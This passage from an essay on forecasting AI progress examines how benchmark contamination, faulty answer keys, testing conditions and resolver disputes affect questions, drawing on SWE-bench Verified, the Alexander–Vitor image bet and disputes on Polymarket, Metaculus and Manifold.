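Companies and independent testers also stop running tests that no longer interest them. Vals AI, which compares commercial models, has archived its MATH leaderboard, where the top models solved more than 90% of the problems. Forecasting questions that depend on such tests can stay unresolved past their due dates. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and was due to resolve that August, but was still unresolved in October. A similar question, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), was due to resolve at the end of June and was still unresolved in November.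 This may be because fewer people were tracking either record by then. A company can also drop a test because its latest model does badly on it, so a resolver shouldn't treat a missing score as evidence either way.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data include the test's items or close copies of them, so the model can score well by recalling the answers. This is a particular danger for factual tests, because memorising the answer to one obscure question may not make a model any less likely to invent the answer to a similar one. OpenAI made the SimpleQA questions and answers public, so any later model may have been trained on them. The same danger arises in private bets when the bettors publish their test prompts in advance, as happened in a 2022 bet on image generation.

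The rule in Steinhardt's contest excluded models that developers had trained *specifically* on the test, but not models whose training data happened to include a web page with the questions. A stricter rule would be hard to enforce because developers seldom publish their training data. The resolver can instead look for indirect signs, such as a much higher score on the public questions than on new ones of the same kind.

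### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified had both contamination and bad grading. It consists of 500 problems that programmers reported in real software projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that the industry switch to SWE-bench Pro.

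The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the faulty ones would score about 84%.

Forecasters had not allowed for such a ceiling. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which they expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be near 90% at the end of 2025, but it was near 80%. Slower progress than they expected may explain part of the shortfall, but if models could not pass most of the faulty problems, they could not have reached 90% either. A model could pass some of these problems by happening to write the fix in the form the tests required, or by reproducing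 the original fix from its training data. Above a certain point, a higher score may therefore be a sign of contamination.

The same reasoning applies to SimpleQA thresholds. About 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, so a criterion of 95% correct answers is attainable, but one of 99% probably isn't.

Models can now outperform the people who write a benchmark's answer key. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its answers were at first marked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. With 50 problems, each corrected mark moves the score by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close question.

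Criteria should specify whether the benchmark's original answer key or a corrected one counts, and who may correct it. If reviewers recheck only the answers marked wrong, as people naturally do when a strong model fails, corrections can only raise the score. To reduce this bias, they should also recheck a sample of the answers marked right, since a model may have matched an error in the key.

The grader can also introduce error. OpenAI uses a ChatGPT model to compare each SimpleQA answer with the key. If another tester uses a different grading model, or OpenAI updates its own, the same answers may receive different marks. Most answers are easy to grade because the expected answer is a name, number or date, so the effect should usually be small, but it could change the outcome when a score is close to the threshold.

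### What counts as taking the test

Two testers can get different scores from the same model on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 of 500 problems that work on its computers. A model that solved 400 of those would score 82.6%, but if it failed the other 16, it would score 80% on the full set. In February 2026, Epoch AI also substantially upgraded the software that lets a model read files and run commands during the test. A forecast question that compares scores from before and after the upgrade would partly measure the upgrade.

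Tools can change a score much more. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. When a reader of Steinhardt's review suggested that this was the new record, another objected that calculators weren't allowed. Many competition problems become far easier if a program can try 1,000 possible answers. But the restriction appeared in an early 2022 comment on a different Metaculus question, and another reader found nothing in the relevant question's text that ruled out tools. A bet on the same benchmark, *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, avoided this argument by including "using a no-calculator rule" in its claim.

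Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, a market on a very hard academic test, also had to ask whether web search was allowed. One thought any tool was fine because the system would still be AI. Another asked about a tool that let the model chat with human experts.

The number of attempts also matters. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, a trader cited a score of 57% for all the models' runs combined, while others debated what a single model could do without retries. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a more extreme case from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Claude made 128 attempts of 30 minutes each, and an automatic scoring program selected the best. This met a forecast question's criteria because the attempts together cost less than paying a person to do the work.

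Counting the best attempt makes sense when the user can recognise a good result and discard the rest. In a question about a failure mode, it would hide how often the model fails. A model that invents something in half of its answers is almost certain to produce at least one answer without inventions in 128 attempts, but someone who asks once has an even chance of getting a false one. Criteria for hallucinations should therefore use the average over all attempts, though criteria for jailbreaks might count a single success by the attacker, depending on the threat model.

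### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest protection against a missing score is a fallback source. The criteria can specify the developer's own score, then a named independent tester's if the developer has none, and annulment if neither exists. The writer has to fix this order in advance because the sources may disagree, and forecasters will favour whichever one helps them. If the test is public, as SimpleQA is, the writer can instead set aside money for somebody to run it. That person needs access to the model as it existed at the deadline, which the company may since have changed or withdrawn. Switching to a successor test is riskier because the scores aren't equivalent. For example, 80% on SWE-bench Pro isn't the same achievement as 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so the criteria should treat the successor as a separate question.

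Held-out items, which the tester keeps private, make contamination less likely. But outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes, so forecasters have to trust the tester. Private items can also leak, since testing a model through an API means sending them to a company's servers. Using new items each time solves this but makes scores harder to compare over time.

A test written after forecasting closes offers stronger protection. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) works this way because its organisers set new problems every year. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* relied on the 2025 problems and required reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. Traders still found gaps. One pointed out that a company could adjust its system after seeing the problems, or run many versions and announce the one that happened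 to do well. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) had given this a 2.3% chance in 2022, and domain experts 8.6%.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, closed some of those gaps at considerable expense. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* explains that the organisers collected problems that leading mathematicians had solved but not yet published, so the answers weren't online. In the first round, in February 2026, they posted ten problems and gave companies and the public a week to solve them. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the researchers ran the systems themselves in the second round, with a 24-hour limit, and anonymous referees met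 for two days in June to judge the proofs.

Despite this care, the press reported the top score in two ways. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gave it as 6 out of 10, while Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, wrote that the best model got "six or seven" basically right. A forecast question with a threshold of seven would have needed to define how complete a proof had to be to count. With only ten problems, a score of 6 is also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88% on problems of that kind.

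New items cost much less when a computer can produce and grade them. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench, which has models estimate the probabilities of future events, so no answer can be in the training data. It collects questions every night from prediction markets and public databases. It tests forecasting, not truthfulness, but a hallucination test could use a similar method, for example by generating questions from official records published after the forecasts closed. Such a test would be limited to facts in a database, and forecasters couldn't know its difficulty in advance.

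An index of several tests is less sensitive to the loss or corruption of any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark uses to illustrate AI progress, combines more than 40 benchmarks. A broad index like this can rise because models get better at mathematics and programming, even if they still hallucinate just as much. An index for a failure mode should therefore contain only tests of that failure, and the writer has to specify the weights, the test versions and how to handle a discontinued test. Developers also still have an incentive to game the tests in an index. The AI researcher Gavin Leech advises against taking even clever composite indices too seriously, because developers are under intense pressure to score well. Including at least one test whose items the developers have never seen could reduce the risk of gaming.

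## The 2022–2025 bet on image composition

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the 2022 bet on image generation with a commenter called Vitor. They agreed on the prompts, the number of attempts, the threshold, the date and a judge. Even so, Alexander claimed victory too early, and people later argued about whether an astronaut in a generated image was holding a fox.

The bet was about composition. Early image models could draw most objects but failed to arrange them as the prompt described. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI systems, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a red cat on a blue dog beside a purple lake, with a black pig flying overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog or a flying pig, and in two the cat sat on the pig.

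Alexander expected researchers to fix such mistakes within months. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the systems had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", which roughly means as hard as building human-level AI. In *My Bet*, Alexander based his confidence on the record of language models. GPT-2 had failed nine prompts in Gary Marcus's tests, and a later version of GPT-3 got between five and seven of them right. Alexander also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had taught the model Marcus's own examples. But he stressed that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because a programmer could fix any particular complaint about ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, and the new version would still have nothing like human intelligence.

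### The terms

On June 1, 2025, Alexander and Vitor would generate ten images from each of five prompts, using the best image model then available, as chosen by Alexander. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If they disagreed about the result, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

| Style | Main figure | Details |
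|---|---|---|
| Stained glass | A woman in a library | A raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth |
| Oil painting | A man in a factory | He is looking at a cat in a top hat |
| Digital art | A child crossing a desert on a llama | The llama has a bell on its tail |
| 3D render | An astronaut in space | The astronaut is holding a fox that wears lipstick |
| Pixel art | A farmer in a cathedral | The farmer is holding a red basketball |

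Three correct images out of 50 could be enough to win, as long as they came from different prompts. If a model drew each scene correctly one time in five, and each attempt was independent, it would have a 99% chance of winning, although a user who asked for one picture would usually get a wrong one. The terms therefore tested whether a model could ever draw such scenes rather than whether it did so reliably.

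### The judgments

Alexander declared victory in September 2022 in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had agreed to run the prompts on two of its models, Imagen and Parti. Alexander counted three successes for Imagen: the cat, the llama and the farmer. Parti had two, and it got a third prompt right in the eleventh image, but the terms allowed only ten. Google had announced Imagen in May, so Alexander concluded that a model good enough to win had probably existed before he and Vitor made the bet.

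However, Imagen didn't generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced every human in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a small hat as the farmer because he thought the substitution had made the prompt harder. The bet's terms didn't allow for replacing humans with robots or for judging the images more leniently as a result. They also set the test for June 1, 2025, and didn't provide for an early win.

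After readers objected, Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine approved the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the llama and rejected the pictures for the other three prompts, so Surge counted one clear success. Even if a tie had counted as a pass, Imagen would have been one short of the three passes it needed. Surge also asked 20 raters to compare Imagen with DALL-E 2. They slightly preferred DALL-E 2's farmer, although Alexander had passed Imagen on that prompt and failed DALL-E 2 on all five. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

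In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer models with ten images per prompt and five raters. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images and the farmer in two, but failed the other three prompts every time. Its eleven correct images were nearly four times the minimum for a win, but they covered only two prompts.

The results from late 2024 were unofficial. Alexander writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that an online forum user reported that a version of Google's Imagen had passed in September, but didn't post the images publicly. Alexander counted three successes in a set of Imagen 3 pictures from December. He tried to get a ruling from Edwin Chen of Surge, couldn't reach him, and let the bet run to its deadline.

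On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander counted five successes out of five, all on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won the bet.

| Prompt | Imagen, Alexander's count | Imagen, Surge's count | DALL-E 3, Surge's count | Imagen 3, Alexander's count | GPT-4o, final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
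| Llama | Yes | Tied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fox | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologised and admitted that, without consulting Vitor, he had "slightly shifted terms", claimed victory, retracted the claim and then claimed victory again. The terms could have prevented much of this by requiring both bettors to approve any change to the prompts and any early settlement.

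### The words that divided the judges

The tie over the llama came from the phrase "on its tail" in the prompt. Imagen had drawn a round object near the animal's rear, but some raters didn't think it was a bell, and others weren't sure whether it was attached to the llama or in the robot's hand. One picture failed because the bell was on the llama's rump instead of its tail. A rater judging whether the model had understood the request might have passed it, but "correct in every particular" favours the stricter reading.

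The word "red" caused problems in all three years because basketballs are normally orange. Surge's raters thought most of Imagen's balls looked orange, and colour was also the main problem with DALL-E 3's farmer images. In GPT-4o's winning set, Gwern accepted the ball as red only after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. That decision didn't affect the outcome, since GPT-4o had four other successes and needed three.

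The result of the 2024 check depended on the terms "holding" and "wearing lipstick". In one of DALL-E 3's pictures, the fox seemed to be wearing lipstick but was floating in front of the astronaut. In another, the astronaut was holding the fox, but it was unclear whether the red on its mouth was lipstick. If either picture had been accepted, DALL-E 3 would have passed three prompts.

Surge AI checked its verdict by asking people who hadn't seen the prompt to describe these two pictures. They wrote that the fox in the first picture was floating, and in the second they mentioned a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been. This is a good test of whether a detail is recognisable, because a judge who knows the prompt may see the detail only because they expect it. But people leave things out of descriptions, so a detail that nobody mentions may still be in the picture. One person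 mentioned lipstick on the floating fox and another didn't.

The prompts were sometimes ambiguous too. In "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Most raters assumed the cat was wearing it, but when Surge compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, one rater said that the better model depended on who was supposed to wear it.

Several of these disputes had little to do with composition. A model that draws an orange ball in a farmer's hands has related the objects correctly but got a colour wrong. The only fault Alexander named in Imagen 3's raven picture was that it wasn't stained glass. Because every detail had to be right, a mistake in style or colour could decide a bet about how objects relate.

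### Two forecasts about 2023

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". It opened on December 22, 2022, and closed on December 31, 2023. The community prediction from 85 forecasters was 90%, and the question resolved no after Surge's January check. Alexander also cites prediction markets where users put the chance that Chen would grant him the win that year at 62%.

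Both figures are about 2023, so neither is a forecast of whether Alexander would win by the bet's deadline, as he did. Neither figure is dated, so it is hard to tell what the forecasters got wrong. If the 90% dates from January 2023, they may have expected image models to improve faster than they did. If it dates from that December, they could already have seen DALL-E 3's pictures, and may mainly have misjudged how strict Chen would be. The gap between 90% and 62% is also hard to interpret, because they may come from different months.

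A numeric question, such as "How many of the five prompts will a model pass?", would have been more informative. It would have resolved to two, and forecasters who expected a near miss could have said so. The yes-or-no question treated DALL-E 3, which passed two prompts, the same as Midjourney, which passed none.

### What the win left open

Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but objected to the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered composition. He gave three reasons.

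First, the prompts had been public for three years. They could have entered the training data, and a developer could also have made extra training pictures for any known weakness. Marcus had warned Alexander about this in June 2022, arguing that it mattered whether the general failure persisted, not whether it recurred on particular strings of words.

Second, a few successes are weak evidence of how a system produced them. A model could have learned a general way to assign details to objects, or it could have learned only about particular subjects, such as foxes and lipstick. Both would produce the same five pictures, and only new prompts could show which it had learned.

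Marcus's third point was that new prompts did produce failures. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, in order from left to right: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

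Alexander answered the point about training data by noting that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus's own tests support this. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it, which is about as complicated as the farmer in the cathedral. The stage prompt was new, but it was also much harder than anything in the bet, so GPT-4o's failure on it shows that success on the bet's prompts poorly predicted success on harder ones, not that GPT-4o had memorised the bet's prompts.

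Alexander had already reported such a failure in his victory post. He had asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. The model couldn't get every detail right. Alexander considers this a difference of degree, since people also lose track of details when they have to draw a long description after hearing it once. He expects models to do better once they can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admits that he can't prove this, and that the comparison is imperfect because the model can refer to the prompt throughout.

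The two views imply different patterns of failure. If the limit is like human working memory, models should fail mainly on long prompts, and each new generation should handle longer ones. If Marcus is right that models don't understand how parts make up a whole, they should also keep failing on some short prompts.

### Marcus's examples in 2026

By 2026, image models had improved on the kinds of prompts Marcus uses, but people were still finding failures. Some of the progress was visible a year earlier. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that a request for a sketch of a ladder with one rung labeled failed three times in November 2024 and succeeded in July 2025. But in another test, a bicycle's second pedal was still missing after two requests to show it.

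Marcus has long tested image generators by asking for labelled bicycle diagrams. In *Image generation* (June 2025), he mocked a diagram by Google's Imagen 4 in which the seat floated in the air. A year later, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he found that a bicycle diagram from OpenAI's new system was better than some of his earlier examples but still had several errors. The diagram labelled the rear brake as part of the frame and the large rear gear as the brake, and a label for a spoke pointed to empty space.

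Others reported similar problems. *AI image (mis)labelling*, an August 2026 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, concluded that picture labelling "still goes badly wrong", citing a map made with OpenAI's tools. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks every new image model for a spider without its left front leg. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closest, but it removed the wrong leg. Attempts to correct the picture produced a spider with five legs.

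The spider prompt counts against the comparison with working memory, because it is short and has only one unusual detail. It fits Marcus's account better, although it is only one prompt. Spiders in pictures nearly always have eight legs, so the model may also have been drawing the usual number.

These are all failures that somebody noticed and wrote about, and none repeats the stage prompt. They show that errors could still be found in 2026, but not how often they occurred. Marcus's forecast therefore looked right as of August 2026, with 16 months to go, but it would be hard to score because he didn't define "easy to find". One possible definition, based on his experience in 2025, is six clear failures found in an hour on the best public model by someone who hasn't tested the prompts beforehand.

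### New prompts after the deadline

Alexander and Marcus might both have accepted a version of the bet that tested their claims separately. It could have read as follows.

1. **Model.** Alexander chooses one image model that is available to the public on June 1, 2025. The testers use that version, and it makes one picture per prompt. It may check and redraw its own work before it delivers the picture.
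2. **Random prompts.** Before the bet starts, both men approve lists of 20 styles and of 50 places, 50 people, 50 animals and 50 objects, along with a few sentence patterns like those in the original prompts. After the deadline, a computer draws 50 prompts at random.
3. **Marcus's prompts.** In the following week, Marcus writes 50 more without trying them on any model. Each may contain up to seven people, animals or things.
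4. **Wording.** An illustrator sketches every prompt before anyone sees the model's pictures. If the graders can't agree that the sketch is correct, they replace the prompt with a new one from the same source.
5. **Grading.** Five graders, whom both men approve in advance, answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as "Is the bell attached to the tail?" They check objects, parts, numbers and relations, but ignore style and shades of colour. A picture passes if a majority answers yes to every question.
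6. **Outcome.** Alexander wins the original bet if at least 40 of the 50 random prompts pass. A second question, on whether AI has mastered composition, resolves yes if at least 45 of Marcus's 50 prompts also pass.

A single sentence pattern, filled with one item from each list, allows 125 million prompts. A developer who knew the lists couldn't prepare a picture for each prompt but could train a model on the patterns. If the model could then draw nearly any scene the lists allow, it would have the ability Alexander predicted, at that level of difficulty. Marcus's prompts test whether the ability extends beyond those patterns. With a threshold of 45, six failures, about as many as he found in 2025, would be enough for a no.

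With one picture per prompt, the test measures what a user normally gets. A score of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 67% to 89%, but it is still far more informative than three out of five. The illustrator's sketches would reveal ambiguous prompts, such as the one with the top hat, before either man had a stake in how to read them.

GPT-4o might well have passed the random prompts in June 2025, given its five successes on the first attempt. It would probably have failed Marcus's set if the other prompts were like the one with the stage.

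## Who decides the outcome, and how disputes are settled

Someone has to decide the cases that even carefully written criteria don't cover, such as whether a basketball in a yellow-tinted picture is red. In Alexander's bet, that person was Gwern. On a forecasting platform, it may be an employee, the question's author or a group of anonymous cryptocurrency owners.

### Platform staff and market creators

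Metaculus' *Question writing* guidelines don't allow questions that leave the resolution to their author or another user. The competition rules in force in August 2026 give Metaculus sole discretion over the final answer.

Staff fill small gaps with common sense. For example, they take a question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 to mean a new detonation, although the text doesn't exclude those of 1945. Common sense was less useful for a question about whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook already had such a feature when the question opened, which the question's author didn't know, so the question resolved as ambiguous. The same could happen to a question about the first model to reach a certain score if an obscure model has already reached it.

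When a resolution source disappears or becomes inadequate, Metaculus tries to find a functional equivalent unless the question's text forbids it. This gives staff a lot of freedom on AI questions, because two tests of factual accuracy can rank the same models differently. A writer who wants only one test to count has to say so in the question.

Metaculus often annuls a question with two reasonable readings, because choosing either would give some forecasters poor scores through no fault of their own.

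Manifold leaves much more to the person who created the market. Its guidelines let moderators correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the creator's choice is at all defensible, moderators can suggest a different one but not impose it. When a creator has disappeared and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree unanimously on a reading. If they don't, the market resolves "N/A", which cancels it.

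### Token votes and exchange rulings

Polymarket sends its hardest cases to outsiders. As of November 2026, Polymarket's procedure for most markets had these steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the outcome stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
2. Anyone who objects puts up an equal bond, and a new round of proposals begins.
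3. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the two sides present evidence in an online chat for 24 to 48 hours.
4. Owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA then vote for about 48 hours.

*Mantic Monday*, a column on Astral Codex Ten, explains why these voters might be honest. Voters in the minority lose some of their cryptocurrency to the majority, so each tries to vote as the others will. If the facts are clear, everyone expects the others to choose the true answer. UMA owners also have a reason to protect the system's reputation, because their holdings lose value if people stop trusting it.

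The incentive is weaker when the text is unclear, since voters then have no obvious answer to agree on. They tend to follow Polymarket's opinion if it gives one. The column describes a March 2025 dispute over a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Traders holding yes shares pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were out of the office, arguing that an apparent agreement in February should count after all. Two minutes before the vote ended, an employee announced that the answer should be no. Voters had no time to switch, so Polymarket changed its recommendation to yes, and 99% of the vote was for yes. The near-unanimous result reflected what voters expected of one another, so it is weak evidence of whether there had been a deal.

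Staff at Kalshi, an exchange registered with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, decide whether an event meets the criteria, so a trader who loses at least knows which company made the decision. Nic Carter, an investor quoted in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), thinks Polymarket should take the same responsibility.

### Named judges and expert panels

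The parties to a private bet can choose a judge before they know which reading of the terms will favour them. Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris didn't do this in 2016, when they bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal products for under $100 by the end of 2021. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the terms. It is harder to find someone both sides trust at that stage, because each can guess how a candidate would rule.

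A panel can also answer questions that have no published source. Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, ask forecasters to predict the best estimate of a "resolution council". For example, the council would estimate how much the Chinese government had spent on training AI models, or the year in which 15% of the designs patented in the United States would be mainly AI-generated.

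A council of experts suits questions about AI failures because it can weigh several imperfect tests instead of relying on one. But someone has to pay the experts, and they need better information than the forecasters had. The list includes the second caveat for a question about how much extinction risk comes from training models of different sizes. A council might know no more about that than anyone else, so its ruling would only be another opinion. But for a question about how often chatbots invent facts, it could read thousands of transcripts that didn't exist when people made their forecasts.

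Metaculus also uses the name "resolution council" for the person or panel it assigns to an important question, and may replace a member who isn't available. A bettor who agreed to a judge because of their known views might not accept a substitute.

### The letter and the spirit

Every resolver has to decide whether to apply the criteria as written or as people meant them. Kalshi applied them as written in March 2025, in a market on how many people had watched the Oscars. The criteria called for viewing figures from a major news source. According to *Mantic Monday*, the *New York Times* published preliminary figures minutes after the ceremony, without describing them as preliminary, and reported higher ones the next day. Kalshi used the earlier figures, so traders who had correctly predicted the size of the audience lost to those who had predicted the preliminary number.

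Polymarket's voters relied more on the spirit of the question in a 2025 market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The rules didn't define "suit", but Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* explains that early discussions had largely settled on a Western-style suit as the intended meaning. Zelensky then appeared in clothes that some news organisations called a suit, and the vote changed direction several times before ending at no. A well-known menswear commentator told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit.

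Following a question's exact wording lets traders check in advance what will count, while following its purpose protects people who forecast what the title asks about. One workable compromise is to use the purpose to choose between two reasonable readings, but never to override clear wording. Under that rule, the voters could defend their decision on the suit, since nobody had defined what counted as a suit. Kalshi's ruling is defensible if "published" clearly included a first report.

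The same choice arises when a chatbot meets a limit on wrong answers by refusing nearly every question. The writer can state the question's purpose in a sentence, such as "This question is about whether ordinary users can rely on the answers they receive", and say whether the resolver may use it to decide the outcome.

Adding definitions doesn't always bring a question's rules closer to its intent. A reply to the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that the more precisely a writer tries to define an outcome, the more likely the details are to depart from the headline. Polymarket's market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela is an example. Its rules defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over part of the country. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government announced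 that it would run the country. The market still resolved no, because the operation didn't seem aimed at controlling territory.

### Ambiguity on contested questions

A question is easy to resolve when everyone agrees on what happened, but then people could also learn the answer from the news. A forecast is most useful as a shared reference when people disagree, for example over whether a peace agreement is real or whether an AI system is safe, and in those cases the resolver has to make the same disputed judgment. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that had this problem in June 2026. The United States and Iran had reached an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" peace.

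Ambiguity also makes a price hard to interpret before the question is resolved. Suppose traders see a 5% chance that hallucinations will disappear and an 85% chance that they will become rare. If traders think the resolver is equally likely to use either standard, the price should be about 45%. If a remark by the resolver then raises the chance of the lenient standard to 60%, the price rises to 53%, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

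A policymaker who consults a single market on whether jailbreaks are solved can't average away its ambiguity. Over many markets, though, a trader's gains and losses from surprising rulings may cancel out. Traders can also allow for the risk of such rulings in the price, and some see it as an ordinary cost of doing business. According to *Strange Judges* (2026), Polymarket notes that only 0.2% of its contracts have disputes that go to a vote, but that figure gives a $345 million contract the same weight as a tiny one.

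### What annulment costs

Annulment is the fairest outcome for people who made one forecast, based on a reasonable reading of the question, and left it alone, but it is much less fair to people who bought and sold before the annulment. Suppose a trader buys 100 shares at 30 cents and sells them at 70 cents, for a profit of $40. If the platform later reverses every trade, the trader loses that profit, despite holding no shares when the dispute began.

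dreev, in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a discussion on Manifold, argues against using the option freely. One reason is that it disrupts arbitrage, which means profiting from a price difference between two equivalent markets. A trader might buy a yes share for 40 cents in one market and a no share for 45 cents in another. If both markets resolve the same way, one of the shares pays a dollar, so the trader makes 15 cents whatever happens. But if the first market resolves N/A and the second resolves yes, the trader gets back the 40 cents and loses the 45. Fewer people will correct price differences if they face this risk.

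A participant in the discussion adds that the N/A option invites abuse. A bettor can notice an ambiguity, say nothing, and buy the cheaper side. If the creator rules in the bettor's favour, they collect, and if not, they point to the ambiguity and demand an N/A. Metaculus partly addresses this by applying a higher standard of evidence to complaints that nobody raised while the question was open.

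Manifold's participants also discuss resolving a market to a probability. If a creator disappears and moderators think there was a 70% chance of a yes, each yes share pays 70% of its full value and each no share pays 30%. Earlier traders keep their profits. The moderators could use the market price as the estimate, though traders might push it up or down once they knew it would decide the payout. One commenter therefore suggests using the price from before anyone knew the creator had gone, or letting a panel adjust it.

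Annulment can distort forecasts even without a dispute. Metaculus warns against questions that have a clear way to resolve yes but none to resolve no. For example, "Will a method that permanently prevents jailbreaks appear?" could never resolve no if it had no deadline. Forecasts would be scored only if the answer were yes, so forecasters would have a reason to say 99% whatever they believed.

### Clarifications after trading starts

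An early clarification can keep a question from being annulled. Metaculus considers clarifications most appropriate when a question has just opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the extra detail wouldn't substantially change the meaning. For example, announcing that a hallucination test excludes web search affects few forecasts on the second day but could reverse the answer a week before the deadline.

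Under Polymarket's rules, a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent, but a dispute in June 2026 showed how hard that is to enforce. Traders were betting on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any of its bitcoin by May 31. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports more than $60 million in trading volume. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. That day, Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline wouldn't count.

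The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power then supported "No". One trader had paid about $35,000 for nearly 50,000 "Yes" shares, at roughly 70 cents each. Another, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because the new note had become part of the rules. The vote is therefore poor evidence of what the original wording meant. Galaxy Research, which studies digital assets, objected that traders had predicted the event correctly and that the platform should make its criteria final when it lists a market.

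By June 1, the note could no longer help anyone forecast the sale and only affected who got paid. If Polymarket had added the same sentence in early May, traders could have considered how quickly Strategy would disclose a sale and adjusted their bets.

A dated log makes such a change visible. Polymarket, for example, publishes its clarifications on a public blockchain. A good log also keeps the old wording beside the new and gives the reason for each edit. Researchers can then treat forecasts from before and after the change as answers to different questions. They would need to do this for Manifold's 2028 hallucination market because of the clarification added in May 2025.

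Polymarket sometimes rules out clarifications from the start, as it did for a market titled "Was Biden senile?", which it expected to be contentious. Traders then know that the rules won't change, but the resolver has to deal with any gaps in them without further guidance.

### Resolvers with a stake in the answer

A resolver who has bet on a question gains by ruling one way. The first time a creator profits from an ambiguous resolution, Manifold's moderators usually just warn them, unless the fraud is very obvious. After a repeat offence, moderators can cancel or correct the market and report the creator for a possible fine or ban.

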